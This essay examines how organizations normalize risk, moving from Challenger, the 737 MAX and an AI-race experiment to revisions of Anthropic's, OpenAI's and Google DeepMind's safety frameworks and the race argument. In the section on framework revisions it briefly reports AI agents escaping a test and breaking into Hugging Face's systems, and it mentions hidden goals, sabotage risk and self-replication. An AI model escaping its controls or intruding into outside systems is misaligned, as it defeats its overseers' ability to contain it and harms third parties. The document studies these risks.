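Nobody hid the O-ring damage. Vaughan found that people throughout NASA knew about it, including those responsible for safety, but relied on the booster engineers to interpret it. The shuttle had some 60 million parts, and reviewers received more paperwork about them than anyone could read. They could challenge the analysis they were given, but could not easily spot a mistaken assumption behind it. A House committee that investigated Challenger concluded that the launch reviews could not catch a design flaw that the project's managers had already judged an acceptable risk.

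NASA had also set up safety offices to check the engineers' work. Staff in the internal office knew enough to judge the joint, but the office depended for its money and authority on the organization it was supposed to check, could not run its own tests, and lost staff as the number of flights rose. An outside panel was more independent but knew too little, because it inspected only occasionally and generally heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already called it serious. After Challenger, the commission told NASA to give a new headquarters safety office direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left each center's safety staff dependent on funds from the activities they oversaw.

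Structural secrecy also affected the teleconference. Participants were in three places with no video link, so they could not see each other's faces or who was in the other rooms. When Thiokol's managers came back on the line and recommended launching, nobody in Alabama or Florida knew that the company's engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at the other two sites had expected the launch to be called off. Some participants kept quiet because they had not worked on the boosters recently, and others deferred to rank. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage but no catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing because, by NASA's customs, it was not his place to speak.

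Vaughan calls these conditions common to all organizations. If every large organization has specialists, summaries and distant offices, their presence at NASA cannot explain why NASA lost a shuttle while other organizations caught their errors in time. Structural secrecy explains how a bad judgment survives once a group has made it, but does little to explain why the group made it.

### Culture or power

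Perrow, one of the best-known theorists of industrial disaster, argued in 1984 that accidents are inevitable in some technologies because their parts interact in unforeseen ways and failures spread too quickly to contain. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. He did not count Challenger among them. In the afterword to his 1999 edition, he objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture understated the power of managers. On this view, managers had the authority to launch over the engineers' objections and used it.

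His best evidence is the teleconference in which four Thiokol executives reversed their own engineers' recommendation. The engineers lost the argument to people who controlled their careers. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but added that he was "not of that grade structure."

Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, extends the concern about power to how companies and engineers talk about "safety culture." She argues that people who use culture as both the explanation for a disaster and the remedy obscure conflicts of interest and differences in power, and often hold the lowest-ranking workers responsible. She exempts Vaughan from this criticism, grouping her with the sociologists who take a more skeptical view.

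Vaughan's account contains an answer to Perrow, that hierarchy worked mostly without anyone giving orders. Managers and engineers had accepted the eroded seals together for years. Vaughan faults the presidential commission for not mentioning how managers' power over engineers stifled the engineers' contributions. But she treats obedience to rank as something engineers learn in training and at work, so many keep quiet without a manager telling them to.

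Vaughan's account seems stronger for 1981 to 1985, when the record shows little open conflict for managers to win. Perrow's seems stronger for the half hour in which Thiokol's executives changed the recommendation. Even then, the executives could point to an analysis that their own engineers had helped to produce. Without it, they would have had no technical argument for overruling the engineers.

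### Boeing and the A320neo

Unlike NASA, which had no direct competitor for the shuttle's next launch, Boeing had a rival when it designed the 737 MAX. Airbus had announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines, and Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the 737, which dated from the 1960s. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing's decision to modify the 737 led to the crashes of a Lion Air jet in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines jet five months later, which together killed 346 people.

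Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Regulators could also certify the MAX as a variant of an existing aircraft, which would spare airlines the cost of training their pilots in simulators. But the 737's airframe was not built for the larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it detected that the aircraft was pitching up too steeply.

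MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. A fault in that sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong, as happened repeatedly on both flights that crashed. Boeing had assessed each change and found it acceptable.

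The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on its behalf. This was legal, and decades of mostly successful cooperation had made it look safe. In its final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had also overruled the agency's own technical experts who raised concerns.

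Much of this fits Vaughan's account. Competition influenced the first decision, and the later ones followed from it in small steps that each passed a review. Delegation made the regulator depend on the company for information, as NASA's reviewers had depended on the booster engineers. Precedent fits less well. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals cause no harm for years, but MCAS was new, so Boeing could base its confidence only on the older 737s, which did not have it.

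Other findings suggest more deliberate decisions. According to the House committee, Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by $1 million if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines, and the committee described a "culture of concealment."

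This makes Boeing an awkward example for Barkett and colleagues, who use it to show that organizations drift toward disaster without villains. They also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure, which is closer to Perrow's account than to Vaughan's. Both processes probably took place. Many of the engineers who approved one change at a time probably believed that the aircraft was safe, while some people who dealt with regulators and customers had reason to keep what they knew about MCAS quiet. In a large company, structural secrecy makes it easier for the second group to exploit the trust of the first.

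### How common the pattern is

Famous disasters are poor evidence of how often organizations drift in this way. The broadest evidence comes from Sedlar and colleagues' 2023 review of 33 studies of high-risk industries. According to Barkett and colleagues, the review found consistent evidence of normalization in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. They conclude that normalization is a feature of how organizations in any industry manage risk under competitive pressure.

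The review found the pattern in five industries, which shows that it does not depend on the peculiarities of spaceflight, but not how common it is. Researchers usually apply Vaughan's concept where they already suspect normalization, so a collection of their studies will contain many examples of it. To estimate how common it is, someone would have to choose organizations without knowing their safety records and count how many drifted, how many began to drift but corrected themselves, and how many never drifted. The reviewed industries also face different amounts of competition. Public hospitals are under more pressure from tight budgets and staff shortages than from rivals, so competition may be only one of several pressures that produce the same result.

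### A race in the laboratory

Unlike a case study, an experiment can vary the risk while holding everything else fixed. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technological race. They analyzed the choices of 338 players in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose "safe" or "unsafe" development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

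Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback that would wipe out their earnings from the race. The final risk was the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the condition. In the 90% condition, a player who chose unsafe in half the rounds would face a 45% risk. Only players who won or tied for first could suffer the setback.

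Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that players would choose safe development more often in the 90% condition than in the 60% condition. But from the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both. A separate test of each player's taste for gambling also did not predict who would take risks in the race, though the researchers had expected it to.

At a maximum risk of 10%, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two conditions. But the researchers added this condition later, after the first results surprised them, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. In regressions that adjusted for nationality, age and other traits, the difference between the conditions was no longer statistically significant.

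The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. A player's odds of choosing unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. This may partly reflect pairs in which both players were bold from the start. The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of regression that gives each pair its own baseline. In that regression, the association was less than half as strong and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

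The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the most detailed regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe after a round in which both players chose safe, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). After a round in which both chose unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player in front was slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

The rules themselves also encouraged some risk. Take a race of nine rounds, the average length, against a rival who always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses unsafe just once wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points, with a 10% risk of losing them even in the 90% condition. The expected payoff is about 99 points:

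(8 × 1 + 2.4 + 100) × (1 − 0.9 × 1/9) ≈ 99

A player who calculated carefully would therefore take at least one risk. But players took about as many risks at 90% as at 60%, even though each unsafe choice added 50% more danger at the higher level, and this is harder to explain by calculation. They seem to have paid more attention to the rival than to the size of the risk.

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show whether competition made people less careful. The players risked only their own small winnings, while an unsafe AI system could harm people who never agreed to the risk. They also saw their current risk on the screen in every round, whereas at NASA the danger had become a routine item in the paperwork. The game is therefore a better test of the amoral calculator theory than of Vaughan's.

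Players could also see what their rival had done in the previous round. Companies usually cannot see each other's internal safety decisions, so if they copy their rivals in the same way, they must often be copying what they believe their rivals are doing.

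## How a decision to proceed becomes routine

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who had to choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, employees of a large organization rarely make that choice again. Someone made it long ago, and it is now part of the procedure. Ashforth and Anand call this process institutionalization.

### From a first act to a habit

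The process starts when someone with authority makes a questionable decision or lets one pass. Leaders can have much the same effect by praising results without asking how staff achieved them. If the decision works, people remember it as a solution and use it again when the problem returns, and in time they write it into instructions, forms and budgets. Eventually many employees each carry out a small piece of it without considering whether it is right or what it is for.

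The pharmacy chain that billed Medicare twice for every tenth claim went through all of these stages. In the University of Arkansas account, the official who began the practice could have fought Medicare over the claims it wrongly refused, or accepted the loss. Double billing avoided both, and he reasoned that it spared the shareholders from paying for Medicare's errors. The practice lasted because the work was split among many people, and the clerk who typed the second copy saw only one step.

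Suppose the chain had 100 genuine claims and Medicare mistakenly refused a tenth of them, paying 90. If the chain added ten duplicates, Medicare would refuse about 11 of the 110 claims and pay 99, almost exactly what it owed. If Medicare then fixed its errors, the chain would still send 110 claims, and Medicare would pay all of them. The duplicates were fraudulent from the start, but the official's excuse at least depended on Medicare's error rate. The clerk's instruction did not mention an error rate, so nobody who followed it could notice when the excuse no longer applied.

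Dismissing the people involved does not end such a practice, because their successors inherit the instructions. Ashforth and Anand concluded that "only systemic responses can reverse systemic normalization" (quoted on organism.earth). A later study of Chinese hospitals, where patients gave doctors informal payments in "red packets," used interviews and archives to develop a similar model. *Why is Bribing Doctors an Excusable Crime?*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarizes the model's four parts, which reinforce each other: organizational arrangements, weak supervision, rationalizations and socialization. Supervision is not one of Ashforth and Anand's three processes, but it matters for AI companies because they mostly supervise themselves.

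Releasing a powerful AI model is legal, and the companies publish their rules and the reasons for them, so outsiders can check whether the reasons still hold, which nobody could do for the pharmacy. But a practice can be institutionalized without being corrupt. This requires a decision that worked, a record of it, and enough division of labor that few people have to weigh the decision again.

### Making stopping the routine

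A company can also make caution routine by deciding in advance which findings will make it stop, before a finished model and a waiting market make stopping expensive. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models if our AI scaling outstrips our ability" to follow the necessary safety procedures.

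OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which scored models from "low" to "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, set capability levels at which the company would apply stronger protections.

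These policies divide the work. At OpenAI, specialists test a model, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, experts draft a report on the risks, colleagues criticize it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. Most employees therefore answer a narrow question, such as whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen or whether its filters withstand attack, and few have to ask whether the company should be building the model at all.

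Anthropic has tried to keep the larger question open. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to explain in a report every three to six months whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. This is a real difference from the pharmacy, but NASA also reviewed every launch, and its reviewers accepted burned O-rings for years. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Vaughan found that NASA's engineers had mostly followed the rules before Challenger, so they would have done well in such a review.

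### Three days late

The first large revision of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, shows how hard it can be to tell an improvement from a concession. Anthropic had promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of updates that it completed one round of tests three days late, that the delay had allowed better tests, and that it was extending the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation." (Elicitation means drawing out the full ability of a model, so that a weak test does not make it look safe.)

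The company disclosed three other lapses. It had replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, had left some basic techniques out of its tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the promised safety margin. That margin was meant to ensure that a model just short of a threshold would not cross it before the next test. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

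This resembles the sequence Vaughan found at NASA, where engineers discovered a departure from the standard, judged it harmless and moved the standard to fit. But the explanation is also plausible. A team that must test every three months may keep rerunning old tests instead of designing better ones, and Anthropic kept a second trigger that called for new tests whenever its effective computing power grew fourfold. A change made for good reasons would look the same in this log as one made for convenience. The two would differ in whether the longer interval produced better tests.

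The same revision was stricter in other ways. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could greatly speed up AI research, and began to require written reports on capabilities and safeguards. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs. Its next security standard did not require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders working for a state, and in May 2025 Anthropic extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, not from a few employees stealing one. Eight days after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

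### Clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind added a clause about competitors to its framework in February 2025. The company wrote that some safeguards would do society little good unless every leading developer adopted them. It therefore presented them as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

OpenAI added one two months later, in its second Preparedness Framework. "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards," OpenAI wrote in the announcement, "we may adjust our requirements." The company said it would first confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

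Under these conditions, OpenAI cannot be the first to lower its standards, but it can follow a rival that does. If a rival released a dangerous system with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to just above that level, provided it judged that the extra harm was small. That judgment becomes easier as the rival's system gets more dangerous, because any added risk looks small next to a large existing one. If several companies had such a clause, one careless company could allow all the others to lower their safeguards.

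OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) gives four reasons for the revision: models would soon be able to do severe harm, so safeguards needed more planning; faster releases needed tests that could keep up; a growing number of developers made it important to share ideas; and OpenAI had more experience. None of these directly explains the clause that lets rivals' behavior change OpenAI's requirements. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause, and The Decoder noted that the revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

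The revision was also stricter in some ways. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI added categories for models that could replicate themselves or hide their abilities. For models at the critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it stopped tracking persuasion, in which its recent models had already reached the medium level, and dropped the distinction between low and medium.

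In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) analyzed which actions the framework demands, encourages, permits or rules out, and compared its coverage with a catalogue of AI risks. They found that it required OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of those risks, encouraged the release of models with medium capabilities in areas OpenAI itself associates with severe harm, and allowed the chief executive to approve the release of more dangerous models. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

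This analysis examines what OpenAI's framework permits, so it cannot show that the company's safeguards are weak in practice. A company may do much more than its policy requires. But a framework is supposed to hold when the company would prefer to do less, and whether it can depends on what it permits.

Anthropic's change was the largest. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this with two lists, one of things it plans to do regardless of what others do and one of recommendations for the industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

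Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem." If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but "looks likely enough" to prepare for, so Anthropic was responding to a forecast about its rivals. Firstpost reports that the company also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

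Anthropic's earlier policies had already taken competitors into account. In its 2023 policy, the company could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By version 2.2, a footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. But it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. In 2026 this reasoning moved from the footnote to the policy's introduction.

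The current policy contains three commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
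- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation people usually describe when they invoke the race. In that case Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing." The commitments also depend on evidence about rivals, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether they apply, which will usually leave it free to proceed.

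OpenAI's clause reverses the burden of proof. Its requirements stand unless it confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay do not apply until it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or are being careful. But Anthropic's current policy sets more requirements for using the excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because others pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it did to warn the public. It also needs approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board.

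Semafor reports that a board member described Anthropic's old approach as tying the company to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to want to steer toward the Sirens. Ashforth and Anand used the same myth in 2003, comparing the excuses that groups share to the Sirens' song. Anthropic defends dropping its promise to pause by arguing that a promise it expects to break is worth little, and that stopping alone might not make the world safer. Critics can respond that such a promise is useful only when there is pressure to continue, and that competition was the expected source of that pressure.

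Outside readers mostly recognized version 3.0 as significant. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet and worry that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the earlier versions with strengthening Anthropic's safeguards and getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, but adds that Anthropic had changed its requirements "somewhat when inconvenient."

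### Learning or normalization

Because the technology is new, a company that never revised its safety policy would be ignoring what it had learned, so a revision is not in itself a sign of decline. Barkett and colleagues admit that the revisions so far could reflect either learning or the normalization of risk, and they propose a way to tell which. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new safety information and should refine or strengthen the thresholds. If they are normalizing risk, the revisions should follow competitive events, the procedures should become more permissive, and the clauses about competitors should become more entrenched. They call this a partial test and leave it for future work.

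The table applies it to ten revisions.

| Date | Revision | Main loosening | Main tightening | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed methods | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports | Lessons of the first year |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Adoption may depend on other developers | Security recommendations; plan for deceptive models | Some safeguards help little unless all adopt them |
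| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | No promise to design the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programs | Simpler and more practical rules |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Competitor clause; no tracking of persuasion | Categories for self-replication and concealment | Stronger models, faster releases, more developers, more experience |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None | Insider theft adds little to the relevant risks |
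| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | None | Threshold for harmful manipulation; reviews of large internal deployments | Research on manipulation and on misaligned models |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Regular risk reports, public goals, outside review | Collective action problem |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2 | None | Explicit freedom to pause; Trust can request outside review | Readers found the text unclear (3.1) |
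| Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Fewer staff see unredacted reports; narrower threshold for automated research | Must disclose redactions | Secrecy in a growing company; threshold hard to define |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite begun | None | More monitoring | Breach by its own models; a model near the critical level |

The three revisions whose stated reasons mention other developers, in February 2025, April 2025 and February 2026, each weakened the company's duty to hold back. Of the three that only tightened the rules, one followed safety research and another followed a security breach. This gives some support to both of Barkett and colleagues' predictions, perhaps because a company can learn about new dangers and also give way to competition. OpenAI, for example, added its competitor clause in 2025 and began tightening its rules in 2026 after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into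 the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

The best evidence for normalization is that the competitor clauses have grown. Anthropic's exception first covered a rogue state, then any careless developer, and then the company reorganized the whole policy around it. This is the entrenchment that Barkett and colleagues predict, and it took less than three years.

The February 2026 rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. In the same announcement, the company wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a formal case that the model's possible hidden goals were under control. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.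 A reader can see the rewrite as a response to evidence that fixed thresholds do not work, or as a company changing a rule shortly before the rule would have begun to constrain it.

Small changes to a policy's definitions can matter as much as rewriting the policy. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if overall progress had doubled and looked likely to keep accelerating, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic explained that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement, so it would not count a case in which AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant. But two of the three commitments about competitors,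 and the requirement of outside review for heavily redacted reports, apply only to models past this threshold, so a narrower definition postpones all of them.

The definitions did not all change in the same direction. For models that help create new biological or chemical weapons, later versions lowered the threshold for harm from catastrophes far beyond COVID-19, as in version 3.0, to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. They also raised the threshold for the model's ability, from significantly helping people trying to make such weapons to substituting for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

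Some evidence counts against normalization at Anthropic. The company now publishes more about its risks than it did under the stricter promise, and it has pledged to avoid lowering its public safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them." That pledge addresses the habit of loosening standards, which the Columbia board compared to an elastic waistband. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one goal, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months early. But Anthropic calls these goals public targets, not "hard commitments," so it could miss one without breaking a rule.

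OpenAI's rewrite is harder to dismiss as public relations because the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. However, one of OpenAI's models, Astra, was nearing the critical level in cybersecurity, at which the company had promised in its 2025 framework to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Writing new standards is therefore a way to become stricter, but also a step OpenAI needs to take to continue development. Who applies the standards also matters, but the facts are disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), another article by Constantin, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

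Ten revisions are too few to settle whether a company's reasons for a revision are related to its direction, even if everyone agreed on how to classify them. Six of the ten loosened some things and tightened others, so the verdict depends on which changes a reader thinks most important. Knowing the company's reasons may also influence whether a reader sees a change as loose or strict. Suppose we set the mixed cases aside and found six clear ones, in which all three revisions with competitive reasons loosened and all three with safety reasons tightened. That pattern would still appear by chance once in 20 times if reasons and direction were unrelated. Anthropic also made six of the ten revisions in the table, so those six are not independent of each other.

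Dates do not help much either, because competitive events are so common. If rivals release important models at random, about once a month on average, the chance that at least one release falls in the 30 days before any given revision is

1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63

A careful study would find a recent competitive event before most revisions, including the strict ones. It would therefore have to compare how often such events occur before revisions and at other times, which takes far more than ten cases. The table instead relies on the reasons companies give, which they choose with critics and regulators in mind. Those reasons are probably biased toward safety, so it is more informative when a company openly cites competition.

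Written policies are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after it gave up its commitment to pause. The essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), described the company's recent voluntary steps as ones "we hope to formalize over time." OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gave guidelines for structured safety arguments before large training runs and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. If these efforts succeed, caution will have become routine at these companies the same way fraud did at the pharmacy, with the practice coming first and the written rules afterwards.

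The next revisions could provide a fairer test, because researchers can write down in advance what would count as loosening. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy on how fast AI development should go, and OpenAI has yet to publish the successor to its 2025 framework. The clearest sign of loosening would be a new pause rule that lapses whenever a rival goes ahead.

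## How the AI race becomes a company's shared reason

The competitor clauses in safety frameworks put into writing an argument that people at AI companies had used among themselves for years. Ashforth and Anand's model helps explain what such an argument does for a group, whether or not it is sound. Building AI is not corruption, but rationalization needs only a norm that people hold and a practice that seems to break it. Most people think nobody should expose others to grave danger without their consent, and the heads of the leading AI companies have said that the danger from AI is grave.

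### Eight kinds of excuse

Ashforth and Anand sorted rationalizations into eight types. The table gives the usual form of each and a form it could take in an AI race.

| Type | Usual form | Possible form in an AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | No law forbids it | No law stops us from building the next model |
| Denial of responsibility | I had no choice | Someone will build it whatever we do |
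| Denial of injury | Nobody really gets hurt | Our model adds little to the danger from other models |
| Denial of victim | They deserved it | None |
| Social weighting | Others do much worse | Our rivals are less careful |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I did it for the firm | Democracies must get there before dictatorships |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My good deeds have earned me this | Our safety research makes up for our part in the race |
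| Refocusing attention | I think about the better parts of my job | AI will cure diseases |

Race framing depends mostly on denial of responsibility and social weighting, which means comparing oneself favorably with others. Kaptein and van Helvoort explain that Ashforth and Anand used this broader category to replace condemning one's critics, which was on Sykes and Matza's list. Ethics Unwrapped's *In It To Win*, teaching material from the University of Texas, illustrates social weighting with the excuse that "my competitors are doing even worse stuff." The same page describes an experiment by Pamela Murphy and Brian Mayhew in which people who misreported numbers felt less bad about it if a superior had told them to. A person who believes that competition leaves no choice may feel a similar relief.

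Both excuses appeared in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. Its managers installed software that made diesel engines look clean during tests, and they allegedly argued that "all the carmakers cheated" and that Volkswagen could not compete without taking shortcuts too. *Beyond "bad apples" and "crooked executives"* (2019), an article from the business school ESMT Berlin, takes this account from a book about the scandal. In 2016, Matthias Müller, then chief executive, used the excuse of legality. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the company had misinterpreted American law, and that he could not understand why anyone saw an ethical problem.

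Volkswagen's managers were partly right about their rivals, since American regulators later penalized other carmakers over emissions software. But the rivals' violations did not reduce the pollution from Volkswagen's cars, and a company can use a partly true claim about its competitors to excuse its own conduct.

### From a private excuse to a group's story

A private excuse becomes a group's story when leaders use it to explain a decision, colleagues repeat it, and the group then uses it to justify further decisions. Anand told the University of Arkansas that groups use "ritualized stories" to make questionable acts seem to fit ordinary social norms, and that only the group has to accept these stories.

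*The Power Of Rationalization To Influence Lawyers' Decisions To Act Unethically* (2009) examines this process at AWB, an Australian wheat exporter that paid kickbacks to the Iraqi regime in breach of United Nations sanctions. The article suggests that people in a company who reinforce each other's self-serving reasons can turn them into "organizational facts," and that a reason is easier to use again once it has justified a questionable act. AWB's own lawyers could tell themselves that their job was only to give technical advice on commercial matters, so they did not have to defend the kickbacks.

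According to an ESMT Berlin article, such reasoning should spread best in close-knit groups whose members identify with the organization, find it attractive and personally respect its leaders. These are hypotheses, and researchers still needed to collect the data when the article was published. If the hypotheses are right, a company with a strong mission and admired founders is more exposed than one whose staff only want a salary.

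Ashforth and Anand also thought that a corrupt group needs a "social cocoon" that separates newcomers from outsiders, because the group's excuses would not hold up to public scrutiny. AI companies fit this part of the model poorly. Their leaders publish the race argument in essays, critics attack it in public, and employees read both.

*How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector*, a study by management scholars, shows that people can get used to something they openly condemn. The researchers interviewed 58 managers who worked in or with the Greek public sector, where corruption was an open secret. Most said they took no part in it. They thought it was wrong and should end, but they also treated it as a fixed part of daily life. Tolerating corruption had become normal, which helped it last. The interviewees were evening students at one business school, and some may have concealed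 their own part, so the study cannot show how common this attitude is, but it does show that normalization can happen without a cocoon.

### The race argument, step by step

Inside a company, the argument usually has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI, whatever this company does.
2. The world is safer if a careful builder is in front.
3. This company is more careful than its rivals.
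4. So this company must keep up with them.

People often leave the third premise unstated because everyone in the room believes it. That premise adds social weighting to the argument. The first premise adds denial of responsibility, because it implies that nobody can blame a company for something that would have happened anyway.

Governments use a different version of the argument for racing, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs in order to criticize. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. The governments' version assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone will gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world), that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that some other country is racing or will race. This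 argument rests on self-interest, whereas the companies' version makes the moral claim that the world is better off if they lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe three supporting arguments that their opponents use. The first is that the benefits of AI, such as cures for diseases, are better sooner than later. The second is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use in their work, so slowing AI down would also slow down safety research. The third is that AI may soon speed up AI research itself, so a small lead could quickly become a very large one.

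They present the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and so does B, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

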